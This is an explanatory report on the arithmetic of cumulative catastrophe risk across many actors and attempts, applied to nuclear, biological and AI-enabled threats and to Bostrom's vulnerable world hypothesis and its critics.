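# How small chances of catastrophe add up across many actors and repeated attempts

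## The question and the arithmetic it rests on

Some catastrophes could be caused by any one of many people, groups or machines. A nuclear-armed state might launch by mistake, a laboratory might let an engineered virus escape, or an AI system might help someone build a weapon. Each actor may have only a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, but the chance that at least one of them does is larger, and it grows with the number of actors and the number of years.

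In this report, an actor is any person, group, laboratory, state or AI system that could cause the catastrophe by its own decision or error. An attempt is one occasion on which an actor could cause the catastrophe, whether or not it does. The cumulative probability is the chance that the catastrophe happens at least once across all the actors, attempts and years in the estimate.

### From one actor to a thousand

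Suppose that each of 1,000 actors has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent. Adding the individual chances gives 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, or 100 percent, which is too high because addition counts twice any year in which two actors would both cause a catastrophe.

The chance of at least one catastrophe is easier to calculate from the chance of none. Each actor has a 0.999 probability of not causing a catastrophe during the year. If the actors' outcomes are independent, meaning that one actor's outcome carries no information about another's, the chance that two actors both avoid causing one is 0.999 × 0.999, or 0.998001. Each further actor multiplies this figure by 0.999 again, so for 1,000 actors it is 0.999^1000, or about 0.368. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 1 − 0.368, or about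 0.632.

Writing n for the number of actors and p for the chance that each one causes the catastrophe, the general formula is:

**P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

The number n can count attempts or years as well as actors. The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gave the chance that a civilization survives y years as (1 − P)^(Ey), where E is the number of entities able to end it and P is the yearly chance that a given one does. The exponent counts actor-years, so under this formula 1,000 actors over one year carry the same risk as 100 actors over ten.

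A shorter version is accurate enough for most purposes. The natural logarithm of 1 − p equals −p − p²/2 − p³/3 and so on, and when p is small every term after the first is negligible. So (1 − p)^n, which equals e^(n × ln(1 − p)), comes very close to e^(−np), and

**P(at least one) ≈ 1 − e^(−np)**

For the 1,000 actors, the exact figure is 63.23 percent and the approximation gives 63.21. The approximation is always slightly low, but the error matters only when p is large. It also makes clear, as the exact formula does not, that for small p the total risk depends only on the product of n and p. A million actors with a one-in-a-million chance each pose about the same total risk as a thousand actors with a one-in-a-thousand chance each. If a technology becomes ten times safer per actor but ten times as many actors acquire it, the total risk is nearly unchanged.

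### Expected number and probability

The product np is the expected number of events, meaning the average number of actors who would succeed if the same year could be repeated many times and no success stopped the others. In the example, np is exactly 1, yet 37 percent of such years would have no success, another 37 percent would have one, 18 percent would have two, and 8 percent would have three or more. The average is still 1 because the years with several successes offset the years with none. For a catastrophe that ends civilization, successes after the first make no difference, so the relevant figure is the chance of at least one.

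When np is small, two or more successes are so rare that the expected number of successes nearly equals the probability of at least one, and people who work with rare risks often substitute one for the other. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who studies nuclear risk, does this in a course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, where a 0.1 percent yearly chance of nuclear war becomes roughly 1 percent over ten years and roughly 10 percent over a hundred. The approximation fails as np grows. At 1 percent a year for a hundred years, multiplication gives 100 percent, but Hellman notes in a footnote that the true figure is about 63 percent.

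| Actors or attempts (n) | Chance for each (p) | Expected number (np) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 65.1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 95.0% |

The probability of at least one catastrophe never exceeds np, the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of catastrophe in each. This upper limit is useful when np is no more than about 0.1, but poor when np is near 1. Above 1 it adds no information, because no probability can exceed 1.

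Because the curve flattens near 100 percent, a useful precaution can look worthless when np is large. Where np is 0.1, halving every actor's chance roughly halves the probability of catastrophe. Where np is 10, it lowers the probability only from 99.995 percent to 99.3 percent, but it still halves the expected number of events, and a few more halvings would bring the probability down steeply.

### Hazard rate and cumulative hazard

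A probability of catastrophe means little without a time period, and the risk rarely stays constant throughout that period. Reliability engineers, who predict when machines will break, handle both problems with the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, compares it to a car's speedometer, which may read 45 miles an hour at one instant and a different speed the next.

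IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives the hazard rate as h(t) = f(t) / [1 − F(t)], where F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by time t, and f(t) is how fast that probability is rising. Dividing by 1 − F(t), the chance of having survived so far, makes the rate conditional on survival.

Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H (an integral if the rate changes continuously). The probability that the event has happened by the end of that period is 1 − e^(−H). The reasoning is the same as for the thousand actors, but with slices of time instead of people. Each short slice multiplies the chance of survival by a number just under 1, and multiplying many such numbers adds their exponents.

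At a constant hazard rate of 1 percent a month, H reaches 12 × 0.01, or 0.12, after a year. The chance that the catastrophe has happened by then is about 11.3 percent. If the rate were 1 percent in six of the months and 3 percent in the other six, in any order, the cumulative hazard would be 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24 and the probability about 21 percent.

A hazard rate of 1 percent a month differs slightly from a 1 percent chance each month, which would give an 11.4 percent chance over the year. The difference is negligible at this size but matters when rates are high, because a hazard rate, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.

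Hazard rates also add across independent actors. NIST gives the rule for a system that fails as soon as any one of its independent parts fails. The system's chance of survival is the product of the parts' chances of survival, and its failure rate is the sum of their failure rates. If a thousand actors each have a hazard rate of 0.001 a year, their combined rate is 1 a year, so H reaches 1 after a year and the probability of at least one catastrophe is again 63 percent. The product np in the earlier formula is a simple case of H in which every actor has the same constant rate. H can also include actors of different kinds, and rates that rise or fall as technology and defenses change.

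### Three assumptions

The algebra is correct, but whether it fits a given danger depends on three conditions: every actor has the same chance of success, the actors are independent, and later attempts don't matter after the first success. Sotos states all three for his own model.

The assumption of equal chances is the easiest to drop. If each actor has a separate p, the formula still works if one multiplies their survival chances together, and the approximation uses the sum of the p's instead of np. But the average p can mislead. If 999 actors would never cause a catastrophe and one certainly will, the average is still one in a thousand, but the probability of catastrophe is 100 percent instead of 63 percent. Sotos mentions such a case, a person who learns the necessary skills in order to end civilization.

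Independence is harder to justify, and wrongly assuming it causes a larger error. If a single fault has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making all 1,000 actors fail together, and otherwise none of them fails, the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 percent.

The calculation assumes that one success is enough to cause the catastrophe. NIST compares such a system to a series circuit, where one broken part stops the current. Other systems keep running until several or all of their parts have failed. If the catastrophe in the example required two separate successes within the year, its probability would drop from 63 percent to 26 percent. A city-destroying bomb and the end of civilization therefore need separate calculations, even when the same actors could cause both.

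### Where the worry came from

The idea is about as old as the atomic bomb. In a 1945 speech to the House of Lords, quoted on the online forum LessWrong, the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked whether a scientific society can survive or must destroy itself. He made the argument from repeated attempts without numbers, telling the peers "It is not enough to make war rare," since even rare wars still happen. Humanists UK relates Russell's own account of the response, in which everyone applauded and no one thought his fears excessive, but the peers agreed that it was a question for their grandchildren.

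A 1955 US Army study set acceptable rates for accidental nuclear explosions on American soil, based on how often natural disasters did similar harm. It allowed one explosion per 100,000 years for weapons above ten megatons, and one every twenty years for those under one kiloton. A second report, in 1957, converted these rates into the chance of having no accident at all. In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Hellman describes how he and a colleague worked out that the report's unexplained figures came from the e^(−H) formula over ten years. For the smallest weapons, one explosion every twenty years is a rate of 5 percent a year, so H over ten years is 0.5 and the chance of no accident is about 61 percent. That leaves about a 39 percent chance of at least one accidental nuclear explosion in a decade, at a rate the Army study had proposed as tolerable. Hellman thought ten years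 was far too short a period to plan for, and the chance of an explosion would be higher over a longer one.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, a Pentagon adviser, wrote that "the laws of probability virtually guarantee such an accident." C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a scientist, extended the argument from many weapons to many owners in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a speech from about 1960. He called it a "statistical truth" that if enough states made enough bombs, some would go off through accident, folly or madness. He said it was certain that some would explode within ten years at most unless the powers agreed to restrict nuclear arms, starting with a ban on tests.

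The ten years passed without an accidental or hostile nuclear explosion. The great powers agreed on a partial test ban in 1963, so his condition was not fully met. Even without the ban, an expected number of one explosion for the decade would have left a 37 percent chance of none, so the outcome is much stronger evidence against the word "certainty" than against his reasoning. His reasoning also had a gap, because "enough" weapons make an explosion likely only if the chance for each weapon does not shrink as the stockpile grows. The Stanford University handout mentions one way that chance can shrink. Coded locks against unauthorized use became widespread only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

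Biology and computing changed the size of n. Sotos counts only about two people able to end civilization with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia, but expects biotechnology to give similar power to thousands or millions. The computer scientist Bill Joy had already argued in *Wired* in 2000 that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups, because these technologies require knowledge but no large facilities or rare materials. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the broader worry the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some level of technology almost certainly destroys civilization unless civilization takes extraordinary precautions.

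AI enters the calculation both as a new kind of actor and as a source of skill for existing ones. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, stressed the second role in a January 2026 essay, excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His greatest concern was biology. He argued that most lone attackers are disturbed and unpredictable, and that the unskilled among them stand to gain most from AI that makes mass killing easier. The people with the highest p have mostly not counted toward n because they lacked the ability, and AI could add them. If he is right, multiplying the number of today's experts by an average expert's chance would greatly underestimate the risk.

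### The steps of an estimate

The formula takes a minute to apply. Most of the work goes into finding numbers that deserve to go into it, in roughly this order:

1. Define the catastrophe, and settle whether one act is enough to cause it.
2. Estimate how many actors could do it, and how many of those would.
3. Add accidents and errors of judgment by actors who intend no harm.
4. Correct for actors who differ, who learn from earlier failures, or who share a flaw.
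5. Extend the yearly chance over decades, and work back from a tolerable total to a limit for each actor.
6. Check the result against the historical record and against forecasts.
7. For AI, work out what each further developer or system adds to the risk, and whether many systems would keep one another in check.

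## Deciding what counts as a catastrophe and how many acts it takes

An estimate has to start with a definition of the catastrophe, because destroying a city may take one bomb, while destroying civilization may take hundreds. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom sets a threshold for catastrophe and asks what kind of technology would let a few ill-intentioned people reach it. He concludes with a conditional case for mass surveillance, which has drawn much of the criticism of the paper.

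### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Making a nuclear bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough.

In Bostrom's story, Szilard sees the danger and tries to keep the discovery secret. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret further. The US government could close every physics department, but the expelled students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Once the method was public, governments could ban glass and seize batteries, but plenty of both would remain hidden or scattered. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would destroy many cities.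 The survivors would live under constant surveillance, and the police might execute anyone caught with the materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

Bostrom concludes that humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons are hard to make. According to the physicist Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. This supports Bostrom's conclusion, because if energy isn't what makes nuclear weapons expensive, a world with an easier route to the bomb is not obviously absurd.

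The extraordinary precautions in the vulnerable world hypothesis consist of leaving what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when over 99 percent of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
- No institution can reliably solve global coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
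- People's motives vary widely. Many people act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. These few are the apocalyptic residual.

A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, under these conditions, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Bostrom's other types, which do not depend on the apocalyptic residual, cover states with strong incentives to strike first, many ordinary people who each do slight damage, and technologies with a hidden danger that nobody intended. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

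### From a threshold to a number of acts

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as killing 15 percent of the world's population or cutting world GDP by more than half for over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of humanity, and world GDP fell by 15 percent or less in the Great Depression.

He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know what would justify drastic changes in policing and government. He thinks that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent occasional region-wide destruction. Someone asking about human extinction needs a higher threshold and will get a lower probability.

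We can convert the threshold into a number of acts, meaning successful attempts. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so 15 percent is 1.23 billion deaths.

| Deaths caused by each act | Acts needed to kill 15 percent of humanity |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,230 |
| 10 million | 123 |
| 100 million | 13 |
| 1 billion | 2 |

These figures are rough upper limits. Famine or war after the first attacks would add deaths, and fewer acts might be enough to halve the world economy.

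Two of Bostrom's scenarios show how much the number of acts matters. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. He thinks most cities would probably survive in such a world, although groups such as al-Qaeda or Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, would become much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a team of the same size and skill also needs a year, but it produces a biological agent that kills billions from a single release. He expects civilization to end within a few years in that world. Three successful teams would destroy parts of three cities in the first scenario but kill billions of people in the second.

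A technology that makes extreme harm moderately easy to cause therefore creates a Type-1 vulnerability, and so does one that makes moderate harm extremely easy to cause.

The case of moderate harm depends on the attackers not having to cooperate. Even if one person could easily build a hydrogen bomb, building hundreds and moving them into hundreds of cities without getting caught would be very hard. But hundreds of people who each destroyed one city would not need to meet, agree on a purpose or even know of one another, so the police would have no large conspiracy to infiltrate. Bostrom thinks hundreds of such people plausibly exist, because a randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting this kind of destruction, whether from hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity.

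### The chance of at least k acts

When many independent actors each have a small chance of success, the number of successes closely follows the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events. It needs only the expected number of acts, written λ (lambda), which equals np when all actors have the same chance. If the catastrophe takes k acts, its probability is

**P(at least k) = 1 − e^(−λ) × [1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!]**

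The terms in the brackets, each multiplied by e^(−λ), are the chances of exactly zero acts, one act, two acts, and so on up to k − 1. If one act is enough, only the 1 remains in the brackets and the formula becomes the familiar 1 − e^(−λ). If it takes two acts and λ is 1, the formula gives 1 − 0.368 × 2, or about 26 percent, as already mentioned for the thousand actors.

| Expected acts (λ) | If 1 act is enough | If it takes 10 | If it takes 200 |
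|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | near 0 | near 0 |
| 1 | 63.2% | near 0 | near 0 |
| 3 | 95.0% | 0.1% | near 0 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 54.2% | near 0 |
| 100 | near 100% | near 100% | near 0 |
| 200 | near 100% | near 100% | 50.9% |
| 400 | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |

If the catastrophe takes 200 acts, its probability is about one in a billion billion when 100 acts are expected, and it is practically certain when 400 are expected. Most of the rise happens between 170 expected acts, where the probability is about 1 percent, and 230, where it is 98 percent. When one act is enough, the same rise from 1 to 98 percent takes a nearly 400-fold increase in the expected number of acts, from 0.01 to about 3.9.

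Luck averages out over many acts, so the actual number of acts typically differs from λ by only about the square root of λ, which is about 14 when λ is 200. If a catastrophe takes many acts, its chance therefore depends almost entirely on whether λ is larger than k. Real uncertainty about λ is usually far wider than the range from 170 to 230, and the final estimate has to include it. Someone who thinks λ is equally likely to be 100 or 400 should put the chance of catastrophe at about 50 percent, even though neither value alone gives that answer.

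The formula also assumes that one attack does not change the chance of the next. Bostrom expects that the first nuclear attack by an individual would make the idea familiar everywhere and encourage imitators. Governments would react too, and in his story they start banning materials after a few cities have been destroyed. People could get up to 199 warnings before a catastrophe that takes 200 acts was complete, but none before one that takes a single release of a virus. An estimate of λ for catastrophes that take many acts should therefore allow for how people would respond to the early attacks.

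### More than one person in a million

Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. In a population of 8.2 billion, that means more than 8,200 people. He adds that civilization could not survive if each of them destroyed a city. To kill 15 percent of the population, his threshold for catastrophe, 8,200 attackers would have to kill an average of 150,000 people each.

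He gives no data for the figure, and it counts only people who are willing. To contribute to λ, they must also obtain the means, make an attempt and succeed. Suppose the catastrophe takes 200 acts. If 1 percent of the 8,200 succeed, λ is 82 and the catastrophe almost certainly does not happen, but if 5 percent succeed, λ is 410 and it almost certainly does. We can therefore conclude very little about the "easy nukes" world from a plausible-sounding figure for the residual until someone also estimates the success rate to within a factor of about two.

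If one act is enough, catastrophe is likely even at a far lower success rate. If 8,200 people each have about a one in 2,700 chance of success, the expected number of successes is three, and the chance of at least one is 95 percent.

### What halving the residual would achieve

Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization would reduce Type-1 risk by only about 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be, so nobody knows how many willing users it would take to devastate civilization. He proposes starting from the assumption that each power of ten in the number of deaths is about equally likely, which statisticians call a log-uniform prior. If a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, it may be roughly as likely to let that person kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone.

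Bostrom does not show the calculation behind his percentages, but a simple one reproduces them. Suppose that the number of attackers needed lies between 1 and 1,000, with each power of ten equally likely, and that the residual contains 1,000 people who would all succeed. Every technology in the range then causes devastation. With 500 people in the residual, civilization escapes only those technologies that need more than 500 attackers. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 500 to 1,000 is log₁₀(2), or 0.301, out of a total of 3, so halving the residual prevents 0.301 / 3, or about 10 percent, of the catastrophes. If the range runs from 1 to 1,000,000 and the residual contains a million people, the result is 0.301 / 6, or about 5 percent. With Bostrom's residual of one in a million, or 8,200 people, the result is about 8 percent.

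His own list of death tolls fits the higher figure better. If each act kills everyone instead of a million people, the number of acts needed falls from 1,230 to 1, about three orders of magnitude, but getting down to 5 percent takes six orders of magnitude.

The result also depends on whether the reduction is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original risk. For example, devastation might require anywhere from 1 to 1,000,000 attackers, with each tenfold range equally likely. If only 1,000 potential attackers remain, halving that group lowers the probability of devastation from 50 percent to 45, a drop of five percentage points or a tenth of the original risk.

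A more serious weakness is the assumption that everyone in the residual would succeed. This is nearly true by definition for a Type-1 vulnerability, where devastation is already extremely likely, but false for a technology that remains hard to use. If one act is enough and λ is 0.1, halving the residual nearly halves the risk, just as halving every actor's chance does. If λ is 3, the same halving cuts the risk from 95 percent to 78 percent. Bostrom's claim is therefore no reason to neglect the number of would-be attackers when each has only a slight chance of success.

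The even spread over powers of ten is reasonable for a technology that nobody has invented, but it is a poor description of one that people already understand. Suppose the catastrophe clearly takes 200 acts. Halving the residual removes nearly all the risk if λ is 300, because λ falls to 150, but it achieves nothing if λ is 8,000. The figure of 5 or 10 percent is an average over many such cases, and most of them are far from it.

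Each halving of the residual removes the same number of percentage points, so larger reductions add up. Over a range of three orders of magnitude, a tenfold reduction in the residual would prevent a third of the catastrophes, and a thousandfold reduction would prevent them all. Bostrom doubts that anything short of re-engineering human nature could do that, except in the first years of a new technology, when only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory might be able to use it. Screening a few thousand job applicants is feasible, and it could allow time to develop other defenses.

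### The case for preventive policing

If society cannot shrink the residual enough, it can try to stop the people in the residual from succeeding. Bostrom finds most ways of doing this inadequate against a Type-1 vulnerability. Censorship fails when other scientists can rediscover the secret, controls on materials fail when the materials are as common as glass, and punishment does not deter people who do not care what happens to them. That leaves preventive policing, with surveillance close enough to catch anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction.

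How effective the policing must be also depends on how many acts the catastrophe takes. Suppose that 8,200 people each make one attempt that would succeed unless the police stopped it. If the catastrophe takes 200 acts, the police can miss about 170 attackers, or 2 percent of them, and still keep its probability near 1 percent. If it takes only one act, they can miss just one attacker in 820,000 for the same level of safety. A single country without such policing could make that impossible, which is why Bostrom also calls for stronger global governance.

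Bostrom illustrates the idea with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software analyzes the recordings live and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. He also suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,200 plotters, that would mean imprisoning 820,000 innocent people.

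Waiting for a clear danger before building a surveillance system might not work. A laboratory could publish a result, and a week later a blogger could explain how to turn it into a weapon. That would leave days or hours to respond, but the system would take years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of its powers unused.

One objection is that a government could turn those powers on its own citizens. Bostrom accepts that having such a system on standby, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. He replies that designers could require several independent bodies to approve each use, and could limit what the system reveals to the information needed for a decision. Building a system carefully in calm times might also prevent a frightened government from building a more dangerous one in a crisis. He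 adds that protection against Type-1 technologies might be worth an overall increase in the risk of tyranny.

Only the last part answers the objection directly, and it needs numbers that Bostrom does not give. The risk of tyranny accumulates over time like any other. If a surveillance system had a 0.5 percent chance each year of falling into a tyrant's hands, the chance over a century would be about 39 percent. A world tyranny that killed fewer than 15 percent of humanity and kept the economy running would also fall below his threshold for devastation, although it could count as an existential catastrophe, which he defines to include the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Anyone who uses the 15 percent threshold to judge surveillance has to add the harm of such a tyranny separately.

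In the paper, Bostrom says that the reason for surveillance is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he declines to judge whether it outweighs the reasons against. The news site Futurism attributed a stronger claim to him in its report on his talk at a TED conference, that mass surveillance will be necessary to keep technology from destroying humanity.

### Objections to the hypothesis

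Some critics doubt that the danger is growing. The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2018 blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, wrote that he had not yet seen a data series showing that small groups can do more damage over time. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who held that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's, who had looked at an index of how deadly weapons are. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally deadly per dollar, and the heaviest weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

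The evidence Hanson cites is good evidence against a steady slide toward "easy nukes", and it weakens the case for expecting such a technology soon. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, which needs only one exceptional discovery. Nielsen recalls that even Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Hanson's evidence also predates AI systems that could give an unskilled attacker expertise, which is Amodei's main worry.

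Nielsen doubts that anyone can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that people might ever invent. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which technologies that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if policing and governance stay as they are. He sees a range of positions between the two. An estimate should therefore separate the chance that a Type-1 technology appears in the period from the chance of devastation if it does. If these were 10 percent and 95 percent, the total would be 9.5 percent. Nearly all the uncertainty would be in the 10 percent, which can't be calculated by adding up risk across many actors.

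Other critics accept that such technologies may exist but reject surveillance as the answer. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok favors liberty and technological progress instead. In the comments, he argued that very good vaccines or protective equipment could also defeat an engineered pandemic, and that a state with total surveillance might create pandemics itself to stay in power. One commenter replied that a Type-1 technology is defined as one that devastates civilization by default, so ordinary protection must already have failed. Tabarrok answered that surveillance is then necessary only because the definition assumes it is.

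Bostrom's paper suggests a way to resolve this dispute, because it allows for vulnerabilities to close when a defense becomes affordable. A vaccine reduces the deaths from each attack, so a catastrophe would take more attacks, while policing reduces the number of attacks that succeed. Either could work, but the vaccine has to reach people in time. Another commenter pointed out that an attacker may need to use a dangerous technology only once, in one place, whereas some defenses have to work everywhere all the time.

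In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the philosopher and astronomer Milan Ćirković wants to find dangerous technologies before anyone develops them. He proposes a map of possible inventions and how they depend on one another, so that researchers could avoid the worst. But such a map would also be useful to an attacker. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself increase risk by producing dangerous information, and Nielsen admits that scientists feel a strong temptation to prove that a simple recipe for mass destruction exists.

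Ćirković also objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group of people. He argues that totalitarianism creates many of these people, and he names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death, and she later invites aliens to invade Earth. If surveillance turns into repression, it could produce more people like her, and the larger residual would then seem to justify more surveillance.

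The mechanism is plausible, but a novel cannot show how strong it is. A police system that stopped 98 percent of attackers would still reduce successful attacks unless it made the residual fifty times larger. Bostrom's log-uniform argument also implies that if halving the residual prevents only 5 or 10 percent of catastrophes, doubling it should add few. Ćirković's worry is more serious when surveillance works badly, because it might then create enemies faster than it catches them.

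Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to the thinking behind the proposal. Governments have traditionally invoked security to justify exceptional measures against direct, looming threats. Risks can be distant and uncertain, so exceptional measures against them have no natural stopping point. They also warn that whoever claims to protect "humanity" gets to decide what its interests are, and that a powerful group could present its own interests as everyone's. These objections don't affect the calculation of how many attackers might succeed, but they do make Bostrom's safeguards harder to rely on, because the independent bodies that approve each use of the system would belong to the same unequal international order.

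Nielsen asks whether surveillance could be designed to protect liberty. His goal is "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning a system with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic plots and leave people at least as free as they are now. He does not offer a design, but he is hopeful because most existing systems have had little outside oversight, which suggests to him that better designs remain untried.

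Bostrom suggests that anyone who wanted to act on the hypothesis might prudently begin with narrower measures. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own synthesis machines. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who work with dangerous organisms, and governments could require licenses for amateur genetic engineering. Each measure protects against only some technologies, and perhaps only for a while. These measures limit how many people have the means to attack, so none requires watching everyone.

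## Estimating how many actors could do it and how many would

Limiting who has the means to attack lowers the number of actors who could cause a catastrophe. Whether that is enough depends on how many remain and how likely each is to attack. These are the two numbers in Sotos's model of how long civilizations last.

### Sotos's model

In Sotos's formula, E people can each end civilization with a yearly chance P, so the chance of surviving y years is about e^(−EPy). It falls to one half when EPy equals the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.7, so

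**Median survival time ≈ 0.7 / (EP)**

Half of all civilizations with the same E and P would collapse before that time. The mean survival time, 1/(EP), is about 44 percent longer, because a few lucky civilizations last far longer than the rest.

Suppose that 10,000 people have the ability and that P is 10^−7, or one in ten million. The product EP is then 0.001 a year, so the chance of collapse reaches 1 percent after about ten years and 50 percent after about 700. If a million people have the ability and P is 10^−9, EP is the same, and so are the chances of collapse.

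E already excludes people who lack the ability. Also lowering P because the technology is hard to use may count the same difficulty twice, which would make the estimated risk too low.

### Counting the people who could

To estimate E for biotechnology, Sotos used PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. He found 1,555,661 author names on relevant papers published over eight years, and about 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more papers. The median survival times below are calculated with his formula.

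| People able to end civilization (E) | P = 10^−7 | P = 10^−8 | P = 10^−9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 700 years | 7,000 years | 70,000 years |
| 180,000 (names on five or more papers) | 39 years | 390 years | 3,900 years |
| 1,555,661 (all author names) | 4.5 years | 45 years | 450 years |

Sotos concludes that human civilization has a median survival time of decades to centuries, even with optimistic values of P. Several entries in the table are much longer than that, but they assume that E never grows. If E grows at a steady rate g, the cumulative hazard after t years is EP × (e^(gt) − 1)/g. A median that would have been T years with a constant E then becomes

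**ln(1 + gT) / g**

If T is 600 years and E grows by 1 percent a year, the median is ln(7)/0.01, or about 195 years, close to the 190 that Sotos gives. The 3,900 years in the table would shrink to about 370. Growth also makes restraint less effective. If P were a tenth as large, T would rise from 600 years to 6,000, but the median with growth would rise only from 195 years to about 410.

These results depend on the count of authors, and authorship is weak evidence of ability. A paper's authors divide the work, so the list may include a statistician, or a doctor who supplied samples. Someone who publishes under two spellings counts twice, and some authors retire or die within the eight years. The count also misses people who rarely publish, such as technicians, company staff and scientists in secret state programs. The largest problem is that people who can do biology may not be able to end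 civilization with it. Nobody has shown that any individual can do that today, so E might still be close to zero for Sotos's threshold.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, made a more detailed count for a less extreme event. He estimated how many people, working alone or in a very small group, could make a virus capable of causing an epidemic. He started with people who have the relevant education and enough money, then estimated what share would succeed in a good laboratory and what share of those would also get past practical obstacles and the police.

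| Group | People | Would succeed in a laboratory | Would also succeed in practice | Capable people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a PhD and laboratory experience | 150,000 | 20% | 65% | 19,500 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 52,000 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.05% | 26% | 26,000 |

The last column multiplies the central estimates and adds up to 97,500 people. Righetti's own simulation, which allows for uncertainty in every number, gives a median of 89,000 and a 90 percent range of 23,000 to 405,000.

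Righetti starts with about as many PhD biologists as Sotos has frequent authors, but only 13 percent of them remain at the end of his estimate. If he is right, counting authors greatly overstates the number of capable experts. It also misses most of the capable people, who have no doctorate. Each of them has little chance of success, but they come from a much larger population.

The success rates are the weakest part of this count. The experts Righetti interviewed ranged from those who thought most novices could succeed with online help to those who thought even a trained biologist would struggle outside a narrow specialty. As of 2025, he knew of no public experiment that had measured how well novices do.

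### Cooper's model and the six-hour civilization

Cooper's *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) considers a world where almost anyone could cause the catastrophe. It tries to explain why humans have seen so little evidence of alien civilizations if Earth is nothing special. Cooper argues that any species with the computers to build rockets will almost immediately use them to work out its own genetics, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone.

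Sotos proposes his model as a solution to the same puzzle. The share of civilizations surviving halves with each median survival time, so after 80 such periods only one in 10^24 is left. This works only if EP never falls in any civilization. If one civilization in a million found a permanent defense, about one in a million would survive.

Sotos reports Cooper's figures as 10^10 people, a yearly chance of 10^−7 for each, and a mean of 8,000 years until extinction. In Sotos's model, where one success ends everything, multiplying the same two inputs gives an EP of 1,000 a year, which means a median survival time of about six hours. The mean would be about nine hours, so comparing Cooper's mean with Sotos's median accounts for almost none of the gap.

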